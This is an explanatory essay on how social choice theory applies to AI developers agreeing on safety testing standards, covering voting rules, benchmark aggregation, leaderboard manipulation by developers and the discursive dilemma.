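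There is good reason not to worry much about agenda control. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller show that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' favourites than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. The agenda-setter has more room when the yolk is larger. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the favourites on either side. For three developers, it is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their favourites, and it grows as the favourites move further apart in every direction. To pull the result away from the centre, an agenda-setter would also need to know the others' preferences quite precisely, and the others would have to keep voting honestly while the result got worse.

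Requiring a larger majority can also restore stability. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no rival can get 64 per cent of the votes against the average voter's favourite. But the conditions suit a large electorate whose preferences are spread fairly smoothly, not a handful of companies. In the example above, every winning majority was two-thirds, so a 64 per cent rule would not have changed any of the results.

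The developers could also vote on one dimension at a time, the remedy in Shepsle (1979), *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. They would then choose the median on each dimension, a failure limit of 4 per cent and a cost of $1 million. This result lasts only as long as nobody may propose changing both at once, since Developers 2 and 3 would both prefer 5 per cent and $2 million.

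Separate votes also work properly only if preferences are separable, meaning that what a developer wants on one dimension does not depend on what the group decides about the other. This is doubtful for failure limits and testing costs. To be 95 per cent confident that a model's failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a failure, compared with 14 for a limit of 20 per cent. A developer might well accept a strict limit only if the group also lets it spend enough to show that its models comply.

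Even with separable preferences, voting on each part separately can leave everyone worse off. According to Stanford's textbook chapter, strategy-proof methods of this kind are generally not efficient. Suppose three developers vote on three optional tests, and each wants a different one. A developer gains 3 points if the group adopts the test it wants and loses 1 point for each other test adopted. Every test fails by two votes to one, so the group adopts none. Adopting all three would have given each developer a net gain of 1 point.

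### Comparing losses

The developers missed that gain because their votes did not show how strongly they felt. Arrow's framework allows only rankings, and Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility depends on this restriction. If the group can measure how much each member gains or loses and compare those amounts between members, some rules satisfy close equivalents of all five conditions.

Suppose each developer estimates what each of the three standards in the original cycle would cost it, in millions of dollars, compared with its favourite:

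| | X: shared harness | Y: own harness | Z: private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Developer 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Developer 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total loss | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Largest loss | 8 | 9 | 6 |

The rankings are the same as before and still form a cycle, but the group now has more information. A utilitarian rule, which minimises the total loss, picks Y. A rule that minimises the worst-off company's loss picks Z. The theory allows both rules and does not establish which is fairer.

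Sen proved that the impossibility remains even if each company's losses are measured on its own scale, as long as nobody can say how one company's scale relates to another's. The utilitarian rule requires comparing the size of gains and losses across companies, and the rule that protects the worst-off requires comparing how well off the companies are. If Developer 3 is a small company and the group decides that a dollar should count double for it, the totals become 16, 19 and 11, and the utilitarian choice changes from Y to Z.

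Arrow thought that comparing different people's utilities had no meaning. Companies are an easier case in one way, since they keep accounts in money, but the same $5 million may be trivial to a company with billions in revenue and fatal to a start-up. Some objections to a standard also have no obvious price, such as the fear that an outside tester will leak details of an unreleased model. And a company that has built its business around an expensive way of testing would report a large loss from any change, although it is not clear that the others owe it anything for that. (Philosophers also dispute whether scientists can use Sen's escape when they weigh rival theories.)

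Developers would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Stanford describes a remedy, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which the group picks the option with the lowest total loss and charges each member for the loss its participation causes the others. In the table, the group picks Y. Without Developer 1, the other two would have chosen Z and lost a total of $5 million instead of $9 million, so Developer 1 pays $4 million. Without Developer 2, the others would have chosen X and lost $4 million instead of $10 million, so Developer 2 pays $6 million. Developer 3 pays nothing, because the others would have chosen Y anyway. Under these charges, no developer can do better by lying about its losses.

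However, the $10 million would have to leave the group. If Developer 3 received it as compensation, its payment would depend on its own claims, and it would again have a reason to distort them. Members could also manipulate the mechanism by colluding or entering under several identities, which would be a real concern among companies with partners and subsidiaries.

Bargaining with side payments can achieve some of the same results. Suppose Z is in force and any change needs everyone's consent. A move to Y would save Developers 1 and 2 $5 million each and cost Developer 3 $9 million. Developers 1 and 2 could together pay Developer 3 $9.5 million, and all three would gain. Developer 3 could not then profitably pay for a move back to Z, because it would save $9 million while the other two would lose $10 million. The payments show how much each company cares, so nobody has to calculate it.

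But what a company will pay depends on its wealth as well as how much it cares, so bargaining compares budgets instead of making the comparison Sen had in mind. Payments also fail to stop the cycle if any two developers can impose a standard on the third, because however the money is shared, some two developers could do better by making a deal without the third. Non-cash concessions, such as a say over the harness, are probably more realistic than cash but harder to compare.

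### Ballots with grades, and false reports

Developers who want to keep a formal vote without putting a price on their losses can give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. For rankings, Conitzer and colleagues regard this as the general lesson of research since Arrow. The drawback is that withdrawing a losing standard can change the winner, as it did in the points vote. The Borda count limits this problem because, according to Stanford, it satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which the group's ranking of two options can also depend on how many options each voter ranks between them.

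Approval voting requires less information than a ranking. Each developer marks every standard it finds acceptable, and the standard with the most marks wins. In the original cycle, if each developer approves only its favourite, the three standards tie. If Developer 1 also approves Y, its second choice, Y wins with two marks to one each for X and Z. The same three rankings can therefore produce different winners, depending on which standards the developers count as acceptable. Developers who see the standards as simply good or bad have no reason to misreport their views, but those with finer preferences do.

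Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, a method in which voters grade each option and the group adopts the median grade. If five developers give a standard the grades A, B, B, E and E, its collective grade is B. The collective grade of X depends only on the grades for X, so the method keeps a form of independence. In practice, though, a developer might grade X more generously after seeing how bad Z is. Grades also carry more information than rankings, so they need to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. Comparing losses involves the same difficulty.

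The option with the highest median grade can also lose a majority vote. Suppose Developer 1 gives X an A and Y a B, Developer 2 gives X a C and Y a D, and Developer 3 gives X a C and Y a B. Y wins because its median grade is B and X's is C, although two of the three developers prefer X.

Balinski and Laraki proved that using the median grade discourages lying if each voter only wants the collective grade to be as close as possible to its own. But developers choosing a standard care about which one wins. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied rules that accept every possible set of rankings, always pick a single winner, and have at least three possible winners. They proved that under any such rule, unless it is a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

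Suppose the original three developers vote on X against Y first. If they all vote honestly, Z wins, which is Developer 1's last choice. Now suppose Developer 1 falsely submits the ranking Y, X, Z instead of X, Y, Z. Y beats X and then Z, both times with the votes of Developers 1 and 2, so Developer 1 gets its second choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the Borda count in which one voter out of fifteen changes the winner from its third choice to its second.

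Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees do not think all such voting is objectionable. Developer 1 supported a compromise that it truly preferred to the likely winner, as supporters of a minor candidate do when they vote for a major one. Dowding and van Hees object more to false rankings that don't support such a compromise, for example when a voter pretends to hate a strong rival to lower its score.

A voter also needs to know much about the others' rankings before it can lie usefully. For some rules with many options, the best lie is so hard to compute that the difficulty may protect the vote. It does little to protect a vote among a few AI companies choosing from three standards, since they probably know each other's positions and could check every possible ballot by hand. The median of the failure limits avoids the problem because its guarantee covers only single-peaked preferences, whereas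 the theorem applies to rules that must accept every profile.

### Who gets a vote

Every theorem so far assumes a fixed list of voters. For AI developers, that list is in dispute, and changing it can matter more than changing the rule. Suppose the developer that wants a 20 per cent failure limit gets seats for two affiliates, which vote the same way. The seven figures are now 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and the median rises from 5 to 10 per cent. With four affiliates, it would be 20. Everyone has voted honestly, and the rule is still strategy-proof, which means that no voter can gain by misreporting its preferences. But a developer can still gain by adding voters who share its preferences.

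A rule that counts owners instead of legal entities would deal with subsidiaries, but it would be harder to apply to companies that only hold shares in each other or depend on each other for computing power. Developers could also weight votes by size. This would give more influence to large developers, which have more models to test and without which a standard would not achieve much. But they could use that influence to choose tests that suit their own tools or that smaller companies cannot afford. Weights can also be misleading. If three companies hold 49, 48 and 3 per cent of the votes, any two of them have a majority, so the smallest has as much power as the largest.

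OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a shared standards body. OpenAI confirmed the plan in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would be modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. The White House had told the three companies to find an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays reporting by The Information. Three companies can reach a consensus more easily than thirty, but developers who weren't involved may not feel that it represents them.

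Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to want a vote. They cannot take back a model after releasing it, so they could not follow a rule that requires companies to withdraw any model that fails a later test. Companies that run their models only on their own servers could follow such a rule, and might agree to it unanimously if no open-weight developers vote.

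Who should vote also depends on what the vote is for. Some disagreements about tests are factual, such as whether a high score predicts that a model can help with a cyberattack. Condorcet proved that if voters judge such a question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine about 90 per cent. Adding affiliates that copy their parent company does not make the majority more reliable, but adding outside researchers might help a lot. How much risk the public should bear is not a purely factual question, and developers have no special claim to be right about it.

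The models affect members of the public, who cannot all attend a meeting. In discussing whose feedback should shape an AI system, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect or appoint someone to vote for them. If two public representatives who wanted a limit of 1 per cent joined the original five developers, the median would fall from 5 to 2 per cent. The developers would therefore have a strong interest in who chose the representatives, and those that wanted 10 or 20 per cent might prefer not to join.

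## Combining many tests into one ranking of models

Developers who agree on a set of tests still have to decide which model did best overall. Suppose model A scores 90, 88 and 50 per cent on three tests, and model B scores 86, 85 and 60. B has the higher average, 77 against 76, but A wins two of the three tests. This is like an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates, and the result depends on whether the developers average the scores or count wins.

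### Averaging scores or counting wins

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each test. The usual ordinal rule, mean win rate, compares each model with every other model on every test and ranks models by the share of comparisons they win.

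An average depends on the scale of each test. B has the higher average because it leads by 10 points on the third test and trails by only 4 and 3 on the others. Those 10 points may reflect a large difference in ability, or points may simply be easy to gain on that test. Comparing losses between companies has the same problem. Win rates avoid it by ignoring the size of each gap, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 30.

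Zhang and Hardt restate Arrow's theorem for ordinal benchmarks with at least three tests and three models. A dictator is now a single test whose ranking the benchmark always follows, and independence means that adding a model never changes the order of the models already there. Mean win rate has no dictator and respects unanimous tests, but it violates independence. Their example has nine tests and three models, to which they add a fourth:

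| Tests | Order of three models | Order with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each, and model 3 has 7. After model 4 is added, model 2 has 19 wins, model 1 has 16, model 4 has 10 and model 3 has 9. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, but its rankings give 16, and the order is the same either way.) Model 4 ranks directly behind model 2 on every test, so adding it gives model 2 nine extra wins and model 1 only six. If one company had built models 2 and 4, it would have broken the tie in model 2's favor by submitting a model that is worse than model 2 on every test.

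If no models tie on a test, mean win rate produces the same ranking as the Borda count, which gives a model one point for each model it beats on each test. Majority voting on each pair of models would prevent model 4 from affecting how the others compare, but it produces a cycle here. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tests, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

### Varied tests and unstable rankings

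Zhang and Hardt wanted to know how serious such problems are in real benchmarks, including cardinal ones, which Arrow's theorem does not cover. They measured how much the tests in a benchmark disagree by adding up each model's ranks over all the tests. With n tests and m models, let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

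Diversity is 0 if every test ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings give every model the same total. In the example with three models, the totals are 17, 17 and 20, S is 6, and diversity is 0.96.

Their second measure, sensitivity, is how much the final ranking can shift after a change that should not affect it. For ordinal benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models whose inclusion would change the order of that top fifth most. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which pulls every score on a test towards chance but should preserve the order. Suppose the third test in the opening example has four options per question and someone randomises half of its answer key. The expected scores on that test fall to 37.5 for A and 42.5 for B. B still scores higher on it, but A now has the higher average,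 71.8 against 71.2.

Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the more diverse ones generally produced less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed places was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined very different tests, had a diversity of 0.82, and altering its answer keys could reverse the order of 54 per cent of model pairs. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12 per cent of its pairs could change places. On more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the list.

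These figures are close to the worst case. The search could randomise 99 per cent of a test's answers, and a test with a nearly random answer key arguably should count for less. When at least half of each key had to stay intact, 13 per cent of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change places. Models also do not normally join a leaderboard in the most disruptive combination unless someone chooses them to do so. The trade-off is plausible, because tests that all give the same ranking are almost a single test. A group that wants its standard to cover many abilities should expect the ranking to depend more on details.

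### When metrics give a consistent ranking

The rankings that cause trouble may seldom occur in practice. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues explain that Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to an actual benchmark, because the theorem is about rules that must handle every possible profile (a set of rankings of the models, one for each metric). A given set of models, tests and metrics produces only some profiles. With three metrics and three models, for example, MMLU's 57 subjects can produce at most 57 of the 216 possible profiles. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by assuming that a benchmark could produce any rankings. This assumption is more reasonable for a rule that must also cover future models than for a table of existing results.

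Problems still occur on real data. Gordienko and colleagues treated metrics as the voters and used HELM's results for MMLU, which record response time and answer length as well as accuracy. In formal logic, three models had these results:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
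| Answer length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The search found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 22 models and six metrics give about 30,000 combinations of three models and three metrics in each subject, and a subject is counted if just one of them produces a cycle.

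Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which others are included. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each of 57 subjects and added one more. In 44 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two of the original 15. In high school world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

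Three kinds of structure rule out majority cycles. In the first, the metrics are single-peaked, for example along a line of models from small to large. In the second, they are group-separable, meaning that any set of models splits into two groups so that every metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is on top. Among any three models, one is therefore never ranked in the middle, which satisfies Sen's condition. Both guarantees require an odd number of metrics. The third and strictest structure, distance restriction, allows any two metrics to disagree about only one pair of models, whereas a cycle needs disagreement about three pairs.

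To see how often these structures occur, the researchers combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. Single-peakedness was the most common of the three:

| Metrics | Settings tested | Single-peaked on all 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 415 | 411 |
| Including time, length or both | 3,071 | 1,015 |
| All | 3,486 | 1,426 |

Group separability held on all subjects in 1,208 settings, and distance restriction did in 461. At least one of the three conditions held in 1,620 settings, a little under half.

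The near-perfect result for accuracy does not mean much, because the four accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow around the right answer, so they rank models almost identically. Combining one of them with both time and length better shows what happens when metrics measure different things. With that combination, 40 per cent of the profiles on individual subjects were single-peaked, but 81 per cent still gave a consistent majority ranking.

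Across all settings, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 per cent of 198,702 profiles, compared with the 66.64 per cent expected from random rankings. But most of the model sets had only three to five members, which makes cycles less likely. For the largest set, with nine models, the figure for three metrics was 80 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for random rankings. When the researchers broke ties at random instead of alphabetically, the share of settings that were single-peaked on every subject fell from 41 to 30 per cent.

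The structures were much rarer on OpenML, where seven classification algorithms competed on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the datasets was single-peaked and only four were group-separable. Even so, 40 gave a consistent majority ranking, and on another 21 one algorithm beat all the others. The structures are sufficient to prevent cycles but not necessary, and Gordienko and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that goes on when they are absent:

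1. Turn each metric into a ranking and check for the three structures. If at least one holds throughout, rank the models by majority.
2. Otherwise, check the majority results directly and report the ranking if it is consistent.
3. If it is not, see whether one model still beats every other.
4. If none does, take the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. Publish it as a shortlist with the conflicts inside it, and choose from it according to the purpose, for example by accuracy.

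The last step narrowed the choice on 18 of the 19 remaining OpenML datasets. The first step is hardly necessary for a finished table of results, since anyone can check the table for cycles directly. It is probably more useful for explaining why a ranking is consistent.

The researchers combine the rankings from different subjects using a kind of median ranking, which keeps the comparisons that large groups of subjects share. They also recommend checking how much the result depends on which questions are included. When they drew new samples from the MMLU questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87 per cent of the samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76 per cent.

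### Training on the test

The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare training a model on test questions to bribing voters. They assumed that a developer could get a perfect score on any test it trained on, with no effect on the others, and worked out the smallest number of tests it would need to put its model first. They did this for every model on two benchmarks and reported the median:

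| Rule | Can a new model reorder the others? | MMLU subjects needed, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | No | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | No | 23 | 12 |
| Majority on each pair | No, but cycles can occur | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | Yes | 44.5 | 22 |

When models are ranked by average score, the developer should focus on the tests where its model has the most room to improve. A model that trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 57 subjects is 285 points behind in total, and could make up the difference by raising its score from 50 to 100 per cent on only six subjects. When models are ranked by mean win rate, coming first on a test counts the same whether the margin is large or small, so the developer usually has to improve on many more tests.

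Finding the cheapest set of tests under mean win rate is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, because standard optimisation software found the exact answer for both benchmarks, including one with 4,507 models.

The medians also describe a typical model, but cheating matters most among models already close to the top. Of the 22 models on MMLU, three could take first place under averaging by training on five subjects or fewer, and one could under mean win rate. This difference between the two methods is much smaller than the one in the table. In practice, training on leaked questions may also raise scores only partly and harm performance elsewhere.

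Mean win rate resists this kind of manipulation better than the other rules, but the calculation assumes a fixed list of models. A developer that can add models can more easily submit a slightly worse version of its own model, as in the nine-test example.

HELM has used both approaches. It first used mean win rate because its tests had metrics on different scales that could not sensibly be averaged. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs HELM, then introduced a new leaderboard that ranked models by average score, in *HELM Capabilities* (2025). Gordienko and colleagues write that CRFM switched because win rates depended on which models were compared and were sensitive to small differences in scores. HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

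### Leaderboards built from human votes

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, ranks models by asking people instead of setting tests. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Counting each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site uses a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a score s and assumes that

probability that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y)).

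If model X's score is 1.1 higher than model Y's, X should win about 75 per cent of the time, and if it is 2.2 higher, about 90 per cent. The operator chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, after correcting for how often it showed each pair of models. Since every model gets one score, the ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X in the votes.

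The formula also assumes that the probability of a win does not depend on who is voting. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that a ranking based on this assumption can hide disagreement between groups of users. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40 per cent rank them in the opposite order. The leaderboard's top three are a, b and c, the models the minority likes least. Haghtalab and colleagues then construct a second population in which every pair of models gets the same 60 to 40 split, but every user's favourite is a, b or c. The Bradley–Terry ranking is the same for both populations.

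They tell the two cases apart with a condition called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if, for each model left out, no more than 1/k of users prefer it to everything on the list. In the first population, 40 per cent of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the list is unstable. Replacing c with f would make it stable, because every user's favourite would then be on it. A ranking is locally stable if the lists formed by its top one, top two, top three and so on are all locally stable.

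Haghtalab and colleagues tested this with simulated users based on LMArena votes. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and built groups of users around the rankings for the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a category mostly agreed, the top four and top five of the Bradley–Terry ranking were unstable. When they disagreed more, only the top five was unstable, and when they disagreed a great deal, no group was large enough to make the ranking unstable. Their own ranking methods were stable in every simulation.

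This is stronger evidence that a problem may exist than that a replacement is ready. For a list of k models, the proof for the main method guarantees only that no more than about 16/k of users will prefer an excluded model. This guarantee is meaningless for a top ten, because 16/10 is more than 100% of users. The guarantee for a full ranking is weaker still. The methods also must choose which pairs of models each user sees, so the researchers could not run them on existing votes, and they assume that a user's preferences stay the same across prompts. Publishing a separate ranking for each kind of prompt would be simpler, but someone would have to choose the categories, and users within a category may still want different things.

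### Selective submission

A leaderboard also depends on which models its operator accepts and which results it publishes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that a few developers, mainly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4.

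Choosing the highest of many results raises the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose chance moves each version's score up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will then score about 10 points too high on average. Collecting new votes after the release would remove this error, but not the advantage of finding the version that Arena users like most, which may or may not be better for anyone else.

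Private tests also give a developer more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. This suggests that developers with more data can adapt their models to the Arena, though the experiment does not show how much the same data would help on the live leaderboard.

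The operator had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Of the models it dropped silently, 64 per cent were open-weight or fully open-source. Dropping models can make the remaining scores less reliable, because the Bradley–Terry method treats old and new votes as comparable even if users have started asking different questions.

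Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study because the site seemed to show their open-weight model less often than proprietary ones, and they submitted private versions to measure the benefit of private testing. They acknowledge these interests, and they acknowledge that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release. They mainly recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time.

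Cohere's staff had raised the matter with the organisers in November 2024. The following month the organisers published a policy that promised consistent sampling of models, but Singh and colleagues continued to see differences. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, the leaderboard calculates a margin of error for each score and shows models as tied when their margins overlap. This helps readers ignore small gaps, but it does not correct for selection, because an ordinary margin of error does not account for a score being the best of 27.

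### Before adopting a composite score

A group of developers should first ask whether it needs a ranking. A ranking helps a buyer find the best model, but a safety standard has to establish whether each model is acceptable. Averaging test results is a poor way to do that because a good result can make up for a bad one. A model that refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests about one subject and 61 per cent about another has the same average as a model that refuses 80 per cent of both. If the group would not accept 61 per cent, it should set a minimum for each test.

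If the group does want a ranking, its choice of tests already affects how much each ability counts, even if every test gets one vote. For example, if four of six metrics measure accuracy in nearly the same way, accuracy will almost always outvote time and length. The group could count those four as one, or give weights to abilities instead of tests. It would still have to agree on how much speed is worth compared with accuracy, which no aggregation rule can settle.

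To average scores, the group has to decide how much a point on each test should count, and to use win rates, it has to decide which models to compare. The group can stop new models from reordering the old ones by calculating every win rate against a fixed panel of models. It would need to replace the panel once most new models beat every model in it, which could change the ranking.

The rules on submissions need the same attention as the formula. They should cover how many versions of a model a developer may enter, whether it can withdraw a result, and when the operator may remove a model. Without such rules, a developer may be able to raise its ranking by entering more versions, whatever the formula.

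Developers would probably find it easier to agree on all of this before anyone has tested the models. Once the results are known, A's developer in the opening example would argue for counting wins and B's developer would argue for averages, and each could give a respectable reason.

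## Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

A group of developers that requires a test will usually have to explain why, which means combining its members' judgments (what they think is true) as well as their preferences (what they want). A company may judge that its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack but prefer not to test for this because the test would delay a release. Judgments also have to fit together, since anyone who accepts certain claims has to accept what follows from them. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that a group's judgments can fail to fit together even when each member's do.

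### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three developers agree that they should require a test if, and only if, the threat is realistic and the test detects it. Developer A thinks both conditions are met. Developer B thinks the threat is realistic but the test doesn't detect it. Developer C thinks the test detects the threat but the threat is unrealistic.

| | Is the threat realistic? | Does the test detect it? | Require the test? |
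|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer B | Yes | No | No |
| Developer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each developer is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described the problem in courts. Two of three judges may find that a valid contract existed, and two may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, but only one accepts both findings and holds the defendant liable. Philip Pettit later named the general version the discursive dilemma.

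With more premises, a majority can accept every premise even when nobody accepts the conclusion. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise has a majority, but no employee supports the sacrifice.

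In theory, the dilemma is more common than a Condorcet cycle. If every combination of answers to the two premises were equally likely, three developers would face it in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a cycle. For very large groups, List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives 25 per cent for the dilemma and 9 per cent for a cycle. But real judgments are not random, and the dilemma almost never occurs in a large group if each member is more likely than not to reject the same premise.

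List and Pettit proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They wanted the group's judgments to be complete (it accepts each claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts). If a group of two or more people considers two separate claims, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction, no rule can guarantee all this and also satisfy three conditions:

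- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments in which each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

For three developers, the table above is enough to prove the theorem. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many developers support it. "The threat is realistic", "the test detects it" and "we should not require the test" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that it should require the test, which commits it to the two premises it rejected. A similar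 profile works for any larger odd number of developers. With an even number, a tie is enough, because a claim and its negation then have equal support and the group must accept both or neither.

Systematicity is the most questionable condition, as List and Pettit acknowledge, because it prevents the group from treating some claims as reasons for others. The developers could keep it and still avoid the dilemma if they could line up so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of developers, the majority's judgments would then match those of the developer in the middle. A, B and C can't line up this way.

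### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

The developers would require the test if they voted on the two premises and accepted whatever followed from them, but not if they voted only on whether to require it.

List shows that the more accurate procedure depends on what the members are good at judging. Suppose each developer has a 65 per cent chance of being right about each premise, and all these judgments are independent. When both premises are true, a developer accepts both of them only 42 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.65). Most developers will therefore tend to vote against a test they should require, and adding more developers makes the majority less reliable. These assumptions give the following chances of adopting a test:

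| Group and procedure | When both premises are true | When only one is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 developers, voting on premises | 52% | 20% |
| 3 developers, voting on the conclusion | 38% | 13% |
| 9 developers, voting on premises | 69% | 14% |
| 9 developers, voting on the conclusion | 32% | 3% |

Groups that vote on the premises catch more threats, but they also adopt more tests they do not need. A group that considers a missed threat much worse than a wasted test should probably vote on the premises.

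Voting on the conclusion works better when people can recognise a danger but not its source. List gives the example of a space agency's board that has to decide whether a shuttle is safe. Five experts might all think something is wrong, but two suspect one component, two suspect another and one suspects a third. No component has a majority against it, so a vote on each component would clear the shuttle.

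Voting on premises also gives developers a reason to lie. Developer B opposes the test. If it pretends to think the threat is unrealistic, the premise that the threat is realistic loses by two votes to one, and the group does not require the test. In a vote on the conclusion, B can vote no without lying. A company that expects to do badly on a test has a similar reason to call the threat far-fetched, and the others may not be able to tell whether it is sincere.

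### Agreements without shared reasons

A vote on reasons can block a policy that everyone supports. List imagines three legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious and one for economic. Each reason loses by two votes to one. If the legislature may act only on a reason that a majority accepts, the habitat gets no protection.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for decisions that people accept without agreeing on the theory behind them. He was thinking of judges, who can agree on the outcome of a case while disagreeing about the principles of law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue for using such agreements in AI policy so that researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, can cooperate with those who worry about much more capable future systems.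 They recommend the approach when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

Both conditions could easily apply to developers. Suppose one company wants a test of hacking ability because it fears misuse by customers, another because it fears that models will act on their own, and a third because its corporate customers ask for the results. They could disagree about these reasons for years and still choose the tasks, the harness and the deadline. Officially endorsing one reason might also drive away companies that would otherwise have signed. Stix and Maas note that agreements of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They also describe how scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty, partly by agreeing on concrete policy goals.

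Such an agreement gives little guidance when a new case arises. Suppose the three companies have agreed to run the test before every public release, and one of them trains a model that only its own staff will use. The company that fears misuse by customers sees no need for the test. The company that fears models acting on their own thinks the test is just as important here, and the third does not care, because no customer will ask about it. The rule covers only public releases, and the companies share no purpose they could use to decide whether to extend it.

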